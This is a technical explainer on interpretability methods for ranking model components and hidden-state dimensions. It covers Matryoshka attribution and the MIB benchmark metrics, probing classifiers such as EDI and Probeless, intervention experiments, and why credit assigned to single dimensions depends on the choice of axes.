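$$h_i^{*} = \alpha_i h_i + (1-\alpha_i)\,h'_i .$$

Here $h'_i$ comes from an unmodified run on the contrasting prompt, while $h_i$ is the component's output, computed from inputs that earlier blends may already have changed. Arora and colleagues call this blending a soft interchange intervention. Each step ends by computing the gradient of the correct token's lead with respect to the scores and adjusting the scores to increase that lead. For attention heads and MLP blocks, 500 steps were enough, each with one backward pass.

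Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because the constant shifts by the opposite amount. The scores therefore rank the dimensions, but unlike integrated gradients scores, they don't add up to the change in the output.

### What the first step computes

Arora and colleagues work out the gradient that drives each update. With $\ell$ for the training loss (here, minus the lead), it is

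$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\big(g_i - \bar g\big),$$

where $g_i$ is gradient times activation for component $i$, and $\bar g$ is a weighted average of the same quantity over all components. The difference from the ordinary method is that $g_i$ comes from the blended run. A component rises only if restoring it helps more than restoring the average component. The factor in front is largest for weights near 0.5, so training concentrates on the components closest to the cut-off. With the four weights for a budget of 2, it is 0.24 for the middle two components and 0.15 for the outer two.

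At the first step all the scores are equal, so all $N$ components have the same weight, $t = k/N$. The model is then a fraction $t$ of the way from the contrasting prompt to the actual one, and a random budget picks a random point on that path, much as integrated gradients samples its own. The proof shows that after one step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are proportional to

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\rho}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathrm{IG}^{\rho}_j, \qquad \rho(t) = 6t(1-t),$$

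apart from an error that shrinks as $1/N$. $\mathrm{IG}^{\rho}$ is integrated gradients with the middle of the path counted more heavily than its ends. Drawing small budgets more often changes the weighting to $2(1-t)$, which favours the end near the contrasting prompt.

From the second step on, the equivalence no longer holds. The scores differ, and the gradients come from a model in which the components that look important are mostly intact and the others are mostly replaced. The method can therefore pick up interactions that a path of uniform blends would miss, but it takes an experiment to tell whether it picks up anything useful.

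### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025, with standard datasets and a public leaderboard. The part on rankings has twelve task-model pairs. All four models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) do a name task, in which a sentence mentions two people and the model must name the right one next. Three answer multiple-choice questions. Gemma and Llama also answer an easy set of school science questions, and only Llama does a harder set, an addition task and a subtraction task.

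Each example consists of an actual prompt and a contrasting prompt, with the correct next token for each. The evaluation keeps the top $k$ components of a ranking and replaces all the others with their values on the contrasting prompt, this time without blending. The components that stay form a circuit. With $L_k$ for the resulting lead of the actual prompt's token over the contrasting prompt's token, the score at size $k$ is

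$$F(k) = \frac{L_k - L_0}{L_N - L_0},$$

averaged over the examples. It is 0 when every component has its contrasting value and 1 when the whole model is intact. MIB calls this quantity faithfulness, which is a much narrower thing than reflecting what the model does. The main summary is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under the curve of $F$ as the share of components rises from 0.1% to 100%.

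A ranking can cover nodes (each attention head, each MLP block and the input) or edges, where an edge is what one node passes to another through the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues wrote in September 2026, their edge ranking led the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average of 5.6 against the runner-up's 1.95. On the public test data for nodes, Matryoshka attribution beat every baseline they ran. The smallest margin was 0.21, over the older mask methods trained at many sizes, and the largest was 1.79, over a random order. The margin over integrated gradients with 30 steps was 0.78.

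### How a circuit can beat the model it came from

If the circuits matched the full model at every size, $F$ would be 1 and the CPR would be just under 1. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the correct token more than five times as strongly as the full model does.

This can happen because some components work against the correct answer. Suppose three components contribute 4, 1 and −3 to a lead of 2. (The numbers are invented, and the lead with nothing kept is zero.) We can rank them by signed contribution or by absolute size:

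| Order | $F$ with 1 kept | $F$ with 2 kept | $F$ with all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: 4, 1, −3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Absolute size: 4, −3, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

CPR gives the first order the better score because it leaves out the opposing component for as long as possible. MIB's second summary, the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CMD gives the second order the better score, because 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2.5 is. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model computes, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a strong opposing component and ranking it high, because $F$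 is then low. The dispute is about whether a component that works against the answer counts as relevant, which anyone who sorts dimensions by score also has to decide.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for Matryoshka attribution. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compared Matryoshka's released circuits with those of a new method on the twelve pairs. On the sum of 1 − CMD, which can reach 12, the new method scored 9.1 and Matryoshka scored 1.0. Their average distances from the full model were therefore 0.24 and 0.92. A random order has a distance of about 0.75 if its curve stays between 0 and 1, so it would beat Matryoshka, the leaderboard's winner, on this measure. Most of Matryoshka's advantage on CPR came from scoring above the full model. Its ranking wasn't bad for small circuits, though. Its average curve rose earlier than the new method's, and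 it scored higher on a summary that ignores anything above 1 and gives small circuits more weight.

Arora and colleagues name two flaws in CPR. $F$ has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can make up for poor ones at others. The area also counts every percentage point of size equally, although the point of a ranking is to find a small set. The range from 50% to 100% of the components makes up half the width of the area, but there are no measurements between those two sizes. A random order scores near 0 at 50% and 1 at 100%, and the straight line joining the two encloses ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. A random order therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25, which is the floor for reading a table of CPR scores.

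Their alternative, compactness, uses the share $A(k)$ of examples in which the circuit still prefers the correct token, however narrowly, and averages it over sizes on a logarithmic scale:

$$\frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1}\sum_i \big(\log k_{i+1}-\log k_i\big)\,\frac{A(k_i)+A(k_{i+1})}{2}.$$

Going from 0.1% to 1% of the components now counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, and a circuit gains nothing by overshooting. Matryoshka attribution then loses most of its lead over integrated gradients. On the validation data for nodes, it averages 0.48, and integrated gradients with ten steps averages 0.47. For edges, where it won the leaderboard, its default version averages 0.83 and integrated gradients 0.94, even though its CPR score is 6.59 and that of integrated gradients is 1.61. Drawing small budgets more often and optimising with plain gradient descent raises the learned ranking's average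 to about 0.94 too.

A version of the method without learning supports the same conclusion. For nodes, removing the learning lowers CPR from 2.06 to 1.33, which is about what a sampled form of integrated gradients achieves, but compactness only changes from 0.48 to 0.47. So training improves the ranking mainly as measured by CPR, and it hardly changes how soon a small circuit gets the answer right.

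### Where the rankings agree

Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings directly, by correlating the positions that two methods give to the same nodes. Even the weak gradient methods largely agreed with Matryoshka attribution on attention heads, but not on MLP blocks. The methods that scored well (single ablation from the actual prompt, the sampled form of integrated gradients, AttnLRP and the older masks) formed a cluster with Matryoshka attribution.

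Plain gradient times activation fails most clearly. On the name task, it scored 0.25 in GPT-2 Small, Qwen and Gemma, no better than a random order, while integrated gradients with ten steps scored between 1.37 and 1.59. Gu and colleagues found that derivatives predict the effect of attention blocks better than that of MLP blocks, which is consistent with this result, but neither study shows that the non-linearity of MLP blocks causes the rankings to disagree.

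The better methods agree, which is encouraging, but they all used the same prompt pairs and took their reference values from the contrasting prompts. If the pairs don't isolate the property of interest, the methods can all agree on the wrong components.

Arora and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by using a ranking of Llama's nodes from one task to choose circuits for another. This worked well within some groups of tasks. For example, the same two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked highly on MIB's subtraction task, a separate addition task and a task on months. Earlier work had already linked both heads to arithmetic. Transfer was generally better between tasks whose scores correlated more closely. Arora and colleagues take this as a sign that the rankings generalise, but it would also happen if a ranking favoured general-purpose heads that every task needs.

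Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking attention heads on five tasks in three models. They removed the top heads for one task by setting them to their contrasting values, then subtracted the average damage to the other tasks from the damage to that one. All the scores below favour small sets, and values above 1 earn no extra credit.

| Ranking of heads | Keep the top heads | Remove the top heads | Remove, minus damage elsewhere |
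|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Single ablation, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Edge version of integrated gradients, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

In its worst case, Matryoshka attribution scored −0.03 in the last column, meaning that removing one task's top heads hurt the other tasks slightly more than the task itself. Some of the transfer may come from heads that the tasks share. Surprisingly, single ablation (second row) did as well as the best learned ranking, even though it involves no training. For a few hundred heads in a small model, learning a ranking seems to gain little over removing heads one at a time.

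### Training on the exam

Apart from the blending, MIB grades a ranking by the same objective that Matryoshka attribution trains on, measured on new examples. Both replace the components outside the budget or circuit and use the lead of the correct token, which Matryoshka attribution increases in training and MIB measures. Training draws the budget uniformly over sizes, and CPR weights all sizes equally.

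Because the test set was secret, the method can't have earned its high score by memorising prompts. The score still doesn't show that the ranking describes the model, because a method that learned to build circuits stronger than the model would also score highly. Training for ten times as long raised the average CPR for nodes from 2.06 to 2.30, further from 1, the value at which a circuit matches the model.

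Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method also has an advantage on the test that matches its training. They train it by replacing the selected heads, and it beat Matryoshka attribution in 12 of 15 cases when the test removed the top heads. When the test kept those heads and replaced the rest, Matryoshka attribution won 8 of 15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the two training objectives. A fair test would score each ranking on something that neither method trained for. Their measure that subtracts damage to other tasks comes closer to that than CPR does, although it still starts from the effect of removal.

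An engineer who wants the smallest set of parts that preserves a behaviour should still train for that. But someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour needs a different loss, such as the distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which one of the older mask methods originally used. With that loss, overshooting counts as an error during training.

### From heads and neurons to dimensions

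These experiments ranked attention heads, MLP blocks, the edges between them, single MLP neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to represent a vector with a few features from a large learned set). None ranked the dimensions of the residual stream. The algorithm could rank them, since it requires only values that it can blend and differentiate through. MIB's rule for measuring a circuit's size can also already count single coordinates of a block's output. The quality of the resulting ranking can only be inferred.

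We can't choose a method for ranking dimensions by how well it ranks heads and MLP blocks, because the gap between methods can almost disappear when the components are smaller. On an addition task in Llama, integrated gradients scored 1.20 over heads and MLP blocks, while gradient times activation scored 0.14, below the 0.17 of a random order. Over single MLP neurons on the same task, integrated gradients scored 0.99 and gradient times activation scored 1.00.

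The ranking of neurons also depended on settings that hardly mattered for large components. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. Arora and colleagues show that when this constant is very small, the first step reflects only how often a component exceeds the average along the path, not by how much. In some of their tests, the learned ranking of neurons scored worse than integrated gradients on compactness with the usual constant of $10^{-8}$, and raising the constant to $10^{-2}$ fixed this. A ranking of dimensions could have the same problem if a few dimensions have far larger effects than the rest.

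The main reason to try learning a ranking is to save time. Ablating Llama's heads one at a time took Vaidyanathan and colleagues 97 minutes on their slowest task, while learning a ranking took 14 to 16 minutes. The model has 1,024 heads but 131,072 dimensions across its layers, so at the same rate, ablating each dimension separately would take more than 200 hours. The number of training passes through the model doesn't have to grow with the number of components, although more components may need more steps. Arora and colleagues used 500 steps for nodes and 5,000 for neurons.

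## Does a dimension that encodes a property also drive the output?

To find where a model encodes a property such as verb tense or noun number, researchers usually rank dimensions by how well they predict that property. They run the model once over labelled text, save the hidden states and train a probe on them. They don't need contrasting prompts, a chosen output or a backward pass through the model. The ranking shows which dimensions encode the property, but those dimensions may not drive the model's output.

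Suppose dimensions 12 and 308 are both 1 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one, but the later layers use only dimension 308. A probe can tell from either dimension whether the subject is singular or plural, so probing can't show which one the model uses. If we run the model on a singular prompt and replace the value of dimension 308 with its value from a plural prompt, the output changes from "has" to "have", but the same replacement in dimension 12 has no effect.

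### Reading a ranking off a classifier's weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied translation and language models that predate the transformer and read a sentence word by word. Like most papers on this subject, theirs uses "neuron" for any single number in a hidden state, that is, for a dimension. They trained a linear classifier to predict labels such as parts of speech from the hidden states, with the loss

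$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i\mid h_i) + \lambda_1\sum|\theta| + \lambda_2\sum\theta^2,$$

where $l_i$ is the correct label for word $i$, $h_i$ is its hidden state and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The two penalties together make up elastic-net regularisation. The first pushes small weights to zero, which shortens the list of dimensions. The second spreads weight over dimensions that carry the same information. If dimensions 12 and 308 always have equal values, the predictions depend only on their total weight. For a total of 1, the first penalty is the same however the two dimensions share it, while the second is 1 if one dimension takes everything and 0.5 if they split it equally. The classifier therefore gives each a weight of 0.5, and both may rank below a third dimension with a weight of 0.6 that has no duplicate.

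To rank the dimensions, Dalvi and colleagues sorted the weights for each label by absolute size and took the top dimensions until their weights made up a small percentage of the total. They then raised the percentage step by step. Dimensions that joined the list earlier ranked higher.

They tested the ranking by keeping some dimensions and setting the rest to zero. For English parts of speech in a translation model, the classifier's accuracy was 93.5% with every dimension, 84.1% with the top 20% and 21.5% with the bottom 20%. But when they retrained the classifier on each group, the top 20% reached 91.2% and the bottom 20% reached 87.2%. The low-ranked dimensions also held most of the information, but the first classifier had put little weight on them. Giving each word its most frequent tag is correct 91.6% of the time, so a probe can get close to the full classifier's accuracy just by recognising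 the word.

The classifier relied on far fewer dimensions for some properties than for others. For names of months, a couple of dimensions made up a quarter of its weight, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen to reach that share.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT and three other models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT is a 2018 transformer from Google that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They pooled the 9,984 dimensions from all of BERT's layers and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked dimensions that came within half a percentage point of the full accuracy. Part-of-speech tagging needed about 400 dimensions, or 4%. Labeling each word's grammatical role in the sentence, a harder task, needed 1,500, or 15%.

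These counts come from retrained classifiers, so they are more informative than the comparison of top and bottom dimensions. Durrani and colleagues chose the two penalties with an automatic search that rewarded a large accuracy gap between the top 20% and the bottom 20%, then presented that gap as evidence for the ranking. A random 20% is a better comparison than the bottom 20%. In BERT, accuracy on parts of speech was 90.2% with the top dimensions and 28.5% with random ones, but the gap was much smaller for grammatical roles (75.1% and 71.1%).

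### Adding one dimension at a time

Classifier weights have other weaknesses as a measure of importance. If one dimension's values are ten times as large as another's, a tenth of the weight has the same effect on the classifier's output. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) expected selecting dimensions by the probe's performance to be more robust than selecting them by weight, because weights are sensitive to the dimensions' variance, the correlations between them and the choice of penalty.

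Their method starts with no dimensions and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the probe's predictions on held-out data. With an ordinary probe, finding the first of 768 dimensions means training 768 probes, the second takes another 767, and a list of 50 takes more than 37,000. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by modelling the hidden states for each value of the property, such as past and present tense, as a multivariate Gaussian distribution. For any set $C$ of dimensions, the probability of value $v$ is

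$$p(v\mid h_C)\;\propto\; p(v)\,\mathcal N\!\left(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C}\right),$$

where $\mu_{v,C}$ and $\Sigma_{v,C}$ are the mean and covariance for those dimensions alone. One can read both off the full model by deleting the entries for the other dimensions, so a single round of training covers every possible set.

Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 dimensions in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to identify a typical grammatical property. FastText, an older method that produces one fixed vector per word, needed about ten. For English verbs, two of BERT's dimensions separated most past-tense forms from present-tense ones.

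The weak point is the Gaussian assumption. In theory, an extra dimension can never reduce the information about a property, but the estimates sometimes fell as dimensions were added. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this is using mutual information, the amount by which knowing the dimensions reduces uncertainty about the property, scaled so that 1 means no uncertainty remains. True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate falls below zero when a probe assigns high probability to wrong answers. The Gaussian probe averaged −1.20 for random sets of 50 dimensions and −1,067 for all 768.

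Their alternative treats the set of dimensions as an unknown, or latent, variable. During training it repeatedly draws a set, replaces all the other dimensions with zero and updates the probe, so that one group of weights learns to work with any set. The better of its two versions first draws the size of the set and then its members. It averaged 0.18 on the random sets of 50 and 0.71 with all the dimensions. Sharing weights lowers the scores, though. On six properties where it was practical to retrain a probe for every set, Stańczak and colleagues got 0.36 for sets of 50 by retraining and 0.21 with the shared probe.

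The new probe also found that the top 30 dimensions for grammatical number overlapped more than chance would predict between Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic, which would be hard to explain if the rankings were noise. The number of dimensions a property "needs" is less certain, because it depends on what the probe can detect. On the same random sets, the Gaussian probe often had the highest accuracy even where its information estimates were worst.

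### The Embedding Dimension Importance score

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, combined three measures into one score per dimension. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. The sentences in each pair differ in that property and as little else as possible, as in "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". A tenth group, the control, pairs unrelated sentences. They ran every sentence through BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, and averaged each model's last-layer hidden states over the tokens to get one vector of 768 numbers per sentence.

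The first measure is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a dimension's value shifts consistently from the first sentence of a pair to the second. For each dimension, the test takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the dimension doesn't respond to the property, the positive and negative differences should roughly balance. The more lopsided they are, the lower the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance.

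The second measure is the mutual information between the dimension's value, sorted into ten bins, and whether the sentence came first or second in its pair. The third is recursive feature elimination, which trains a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to tell first sentences from second ones, drops the least important dimensions, and repeats until 20 remain. A dimension's score is the absolute value of its weight if it is among those 20, and zero otherwise.

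Karwa and Singh rescale each measure so that, for each property, the lowest dimension gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score of dimension $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{EDI}_j = 0.6\,W_j + 0.2\,M_j + 0.2\,R_j,$$

where $W_j$ is the rescaled negative logarithm of the p-value, $M_j$ the rescaled mutual information and $R_j$ the rescaled weight from the elimination step.

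For negation in BERT, dimension 544 scored 0.9987, and 13 dimensions scored 0.8 or above. To test such rankings, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the top dimension, then added dimensions one at a time in rank order until test accuracy reached 95% of the accuracy with all 768. They also tried the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions, and the top 25 dimensions for each of the other properties.

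| Property | Highest EDI score | Accuracy with all dimensions | Top dimensions needed for 95% of it | Accuracy with lowest 100 | Best accuracy with another property's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.9987 | 99.3% | 11 | 58.0% | 91.0% (tense) |
| Tense | 0.9405 | 99.8% | 11 | 46.3% | 91.5% (control) |
| Factuality ("is" or "could be") | 0.9740 | 99.8% | 4 | 59.8% | 96.5% (tense) |
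| Definiteness ("the" or "a") | 1.0000 | 94.5% | 25 | 54.3% | 84.3% (intensifier) |
| Intensifier ("easy" or "surprisingly easy") | 0.8911 | 99.3% | 19 | 51.5% | 85.5% (quantity) |
| Synonymy | 0.8751 | 74.0% | 392 | 46.3% | 61.8% (quantity) |
| Control | 0.3683 | 52.0% | 1 | 45.8% | 53.3% (voice) |

In a separate summary, the top-ranked subsets reached 93.3% for negation, 98.3% for factuality, 70.3% for synonymy and 50.3% for the control. The negation figure is slightly below the 95% threshold, so the summary may come from a different run. Karwa and Singh conclude that a small subset of dimensions contains the information needed to classify most properties. They attribute the weak result for synonymy to the lack of a natural order for the two sentences. If so, the accuracy of 74% is surprisingly high, probably because Gemini tended to put one kind of word first.

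### What a high score means

The rescaling makes scores hard to compare between properties. Each measure's highest dimension gets 1 however weak the effect is, so a score of 1.0 means only that a dimension came first on all three measures. For example, the Wilcoxon test found no significant dimension for synonymy, yet synonymy's top score of 0.8751 is close to the 0.8911 for intensifiers. A score that high requires a rescaled Wilcoxon term of at least 0.79, so the rescaling must have stretched insignificant differences over most of the range.

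The control's low score has the opposite problem. Every dimension had the same Wilcoxon p-value for the control pairs, so the first term could not distinguish between dimensions. Chance should spread the p-values of 768 dimensions between 0 and 1, so some other processing step probably made them equal. If the rescaling set the first term to zero, as standard software would, no dimension could score above 0.4, and the maximum of 0.3683 is close to that limit. The gap between 0.3683 and 0.9987 is therefore a poor measure of how much more strongly BERT encodes negation than the control.

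The researchers chose the weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, giving the Wilcoxon test the most weight because it had predicted importance well in their trials. The ranking can depend on this choice. Suppose one dimension has rescaled measures of 1, 0.3 and 0, and another has 0.5, 1 and 1. The second ranks higher, by 0.70 to 0.66, but with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the first ranks higher, by 0.745 to 0.65. The Wilcoxon test is also insensitive to the size of a shift, since it uses only signs and ranks. A dimension that rises by 0.001 in every pair gets the same p-value as one that rises by 1 in every pair.

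Counting the dimensions that score above 0.8 doesn't measure how widely a property is spread either. A dimension that the elimination step drops loses the last term of its score and can reach at most 0.8, so the count can't exceed the number of dimensions the step keeps.

The accuracy tests use logistic regression both to help select the dimensions and to evaluate them, so they favour dimensions that suit a linear classifier. Karwa and Singh also chose the size of each subset based on test accuracy, which makes the subsets look slightly better than they would on new sentences. The 100 lowest-ranked dimensions are a weak baseline, because the ranking put them last for their lack of information about the property.

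The control pairs happen to provide a better baseline. They differ in no real property, so their top 25 dimensions should be close to an arbitrary selection. Accuracy in telling present from past tense was 91.5% with these 25 dimensions, higher than with the top 25 for any real property other than tense. So the 11 top-ranked dimensions for tense are more efficient than an arbitrary set, but other dimensions of BERT's sentence vectors also encode tense.

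Some accuracies are also well below chance. A classifier using the 100 lowest-ranked dimensions for synonymy in GPT-2 scored 35.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The printed accuracies imply a test set of 400 sentences, and guessing would almost never score this low on that many. A likely explanation is that the data split often put one sentence of a pair in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. A classifier that recognises the topic would then give the test sentence the label of its near-copy, which is wrong. This would make the low-ranked dimensions look worse than uninformative and exaggerate the contrast with the top ones.

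It is also unclear what the top dimensions respond to. Every negated sentence contains an extra word, "not", which enters the average and makes the sentence longer. In GPT-2, one dimension was enough to reach the threshold for voice and factuality, where the second sentence is usually longer too. If a dimension is 300 on one token and near zero on the others, its average is 50 over six tokens and 37.5 over eight, so a single dimension can indicate sentence length. Testing sentence pairs that differ only by an added neutral word would help check this. Length can't explain the result for definiteness, which also needed only one dimension in GPT-2, because replacing "the" with "a" leaves the number of words unchanged.

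None of these tests changes anything inside a model. Karwa and Singh leave ablating the high-scoring dimensions to future work. The result of such an ablation would also be hard to interpret, because the models don't predict words from the average over a sentence. Dimension 544 helps an outside classifier detect negation in that average, but it is still unknown whether BERT uses the dimension to process negation.

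### A good probe with a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already raised two objections to this approach. The first is that a probe's accuracy on its own top-ranked dimensions depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe, so a strong probe can score well even on badly chosen dimensions.

They separated the two by swapping. They took the linear ranking, the Gaussian ranking and a new one, Probeless, which trains no classifier. Probeless averages the hidden states of all words with each value of a property, for example all past-tense verbs and all present-tense verbs, and ranks dimensions by how far the averages differ:

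$$r_j = \sum_{z,z'}\left|q_j(z)-q_j(z')\right|,$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the average of dimension $j$ over words with value $z$. Each ranking also had a reversed version, and a random order made seven in all. They gave every ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In most of the others, one probe was so much stronger that the ranking hardly mattered. Sometimes the Gaussian probe beat the linear probe's best dimensions even when its own were in random or reversed order. The opposite also happened, because the Gaussian probe got much worse as dimensions were added. A researcher who tested each method's ranking only with that method's probe would have attributed the difference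 to the ranking.

A control with random labels showed that the Gaussian probe did well partly by memorising which words have which label. Its ranking was still good for short lists. With few dimensions, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, and its own ranking became better only with more dimensions. Probeless usually did worse than both. Within each method, the original order generally did better than a random one, so every ranking had some value.

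The same swap would be easy to add to the test of EDI scores. If a different kind of classifier also worked well with the top 11 dimensions for negation, the result would depend less on logistic regression having helped to choose them.

### Changing what a dimension encodes

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection is that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. To test this, they changed the top-ranked dimensions of a word's hidden state at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded which word the model produced at that position. An intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made". If the model produces "prepared" or a comma instead, the intervention damaged something else. Their main measure is the share of all predictions that keep the word's dictionary form but change the property.

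The researchers first tried setting the dimensions to zero, with little success. They could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, and between 200 and 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. When errors did appear, they were mostly common words or meaningless punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the dimensions in reverse order of their ranking worked better than following the original order.

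They then moved the selected dimensions towards the other value of the property:

$$h_j \;\leftarrow\; h_j + \alpha_j\left(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\right).$$

Here $z$ is the word's actual value and $z'$ is the intended one. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked dimension and falls to 0 at the bottom of the selected list. For gender in Spanish, moving 50 dimensions in layer 2 changed 49% of the predictions, and in 37% the model produced the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions changed only 1% of the predictions and never switched the gender.

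Two tests of whether the model uses these dimensions thus gave opposite results. To see how that can happen, suppose ten dimensions each have the value 1 for present tense and −1 for past tense, and a later layer produces the present form whenever their sum is positive. Zeroing three of them lowers the sum from 10 to 7, and the output stays the same. Shifting the same three by −2, the full difference between the tenses, lowers the sum to 4, and the output still doesn't change. Shifting them by eight times that difference takes each from 1 to −15 and the sum to −38, which changes the output. In the experiments, too, small coefficients had little effect. Large ones take a dimension well beyond its usual values for either tense, so the result shows that the later layers respond to these dimensions, but not that their normal values decide the output.

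The table gives the results for the last layer. Each percentage is the share of predictions with the right word but the wrong value, at the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping. The number of dimensions changed is in brackets.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
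| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order in the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for short lists in those tests, had the smallest effect on the model's output, while Probeless, usually the worst, had the largest effect in most cases. Changing the lowest-ranked dimensions didn't affect the output at all. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information encoded in an embedding overlaps with the information the model uses but is not the same.

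The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two older rankings. When a property has two values, Probeless ranks dimensions by the difference in averages, which is also the amount by which the intervention moves them. For any number of dimensions, Probeless therefore selects those that will move furthest, apart from the effect of the coefficients. These larger moves may account for part of its advantage, and they would explain why it also caused more errors unrelated to the property. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless. The gap between the linear and Gaussian rankings is better evidence, since neither was built around the intervention. The linear ranking had the larger effect in most cases in both models.

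Antverg and Belinkov didn't hide any words, so the input included the word the model was supposed to produce. Their experiment therefore shows only which dimensions carry tense or gender from a visible word to the output. A model that has to infer the tense of a missing word from the rest of the sentence might use other dimensions.

Dalvi and colleagues had already found a milder form of the same mismatch. They trained three copies of a translation model on different data and ranked each dimension by how closely it matched some dimension in another copy, without using linguistic labels. Removing the top 50 of about 2,000 dimensions lowered the standard translation quality score (0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point. Dimensions that ranked highly for parts of speech or word meaning affected the translations less than the top dimensions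 in the label-free ranking, but more than the bottom ones.

### Decoding and intervening in current models

Newer work often does both steps in one study. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested how language models assign responsibility and blame. In one scenario, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader does know, and picks that one. The model then rates the general's responsibility as high, medium, low or none. The paper's "dimensions" are five categories from psychology, such as whether a person acted intentionally and whether they could have foreseen the outcome, rather than coordinates of a hidden state.

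For each category, the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. They took the direction defined by the probe's weights and removed the part that overlapped with the other categories' probes, so that a push towards "intentional" wouldn't also be a push towards "foreseeable". They then added a multiple of the remaining direction to the hidden state and recorded whether the judgment moved the way the psychological theory predicts. For comparison, they pushed the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction and in the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

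Those comparisons address whether any push of that size would have had a similar effect, which Antverg and Belinkov's experiment left open. Yu and colleagues report that probes can decode some of the categories at specific positions in the hidden states, and that these categories influence the models' judgments in the way the theory predicts. This is better evidence that the models use the categories than a probe's accuracy alone. But the push changes every dimension with a non-zero weight in the direction, possibly thousands at once, so it can shift the judgment even if no single dimension has a noticeable effect.

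## Is a single dimension the right unit to explain?

A ranking of dimensions divides the credit for an output among the numbers in a hidden state. Those numbers depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes and adjusting the model's weight matrices to match can move credit from one dimension to another without changing any output.

### The same output with different credit

Without normalisation, a hidden state of (2, 2) and readout weights of (1, 0) give an output of 2. The first dimension contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and the second contributes 2 × 0 = 0. Rotating both vectors anticlockwise by 45° changes the hidden state to (0, 2.83) and the weights to (0.71, 0.71). The output is still 2, but the first dimension now contributes 0 and the second contributes 2.

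Other angles divide the credit differently. A turn of 22.5° gives 1 and 1. A turn of 67.5° gives −0.41 and 2.41, so the first dimension seems to work against an output that it used to explain completely. In general, a rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, and so

$$(Rh)\cdot(Rv) = h^\top R^\top R\,v = h\cdot v .$$

The rotation preserves the sum but not its individual terms.

A better attribution method doesn't solve this, because all the methods give the same result on a linear readout once the reference value is fixed. Even ablation depends on the axes. Setting the first dimension to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0 in the original model and changes nothing in the rotated one. Both results are correct, because the two experiments remove different directions. The first axis of the rotated model corresponds to the direction (0.71, −0.71) in the original, and the state (2, 2) has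 no component along it.

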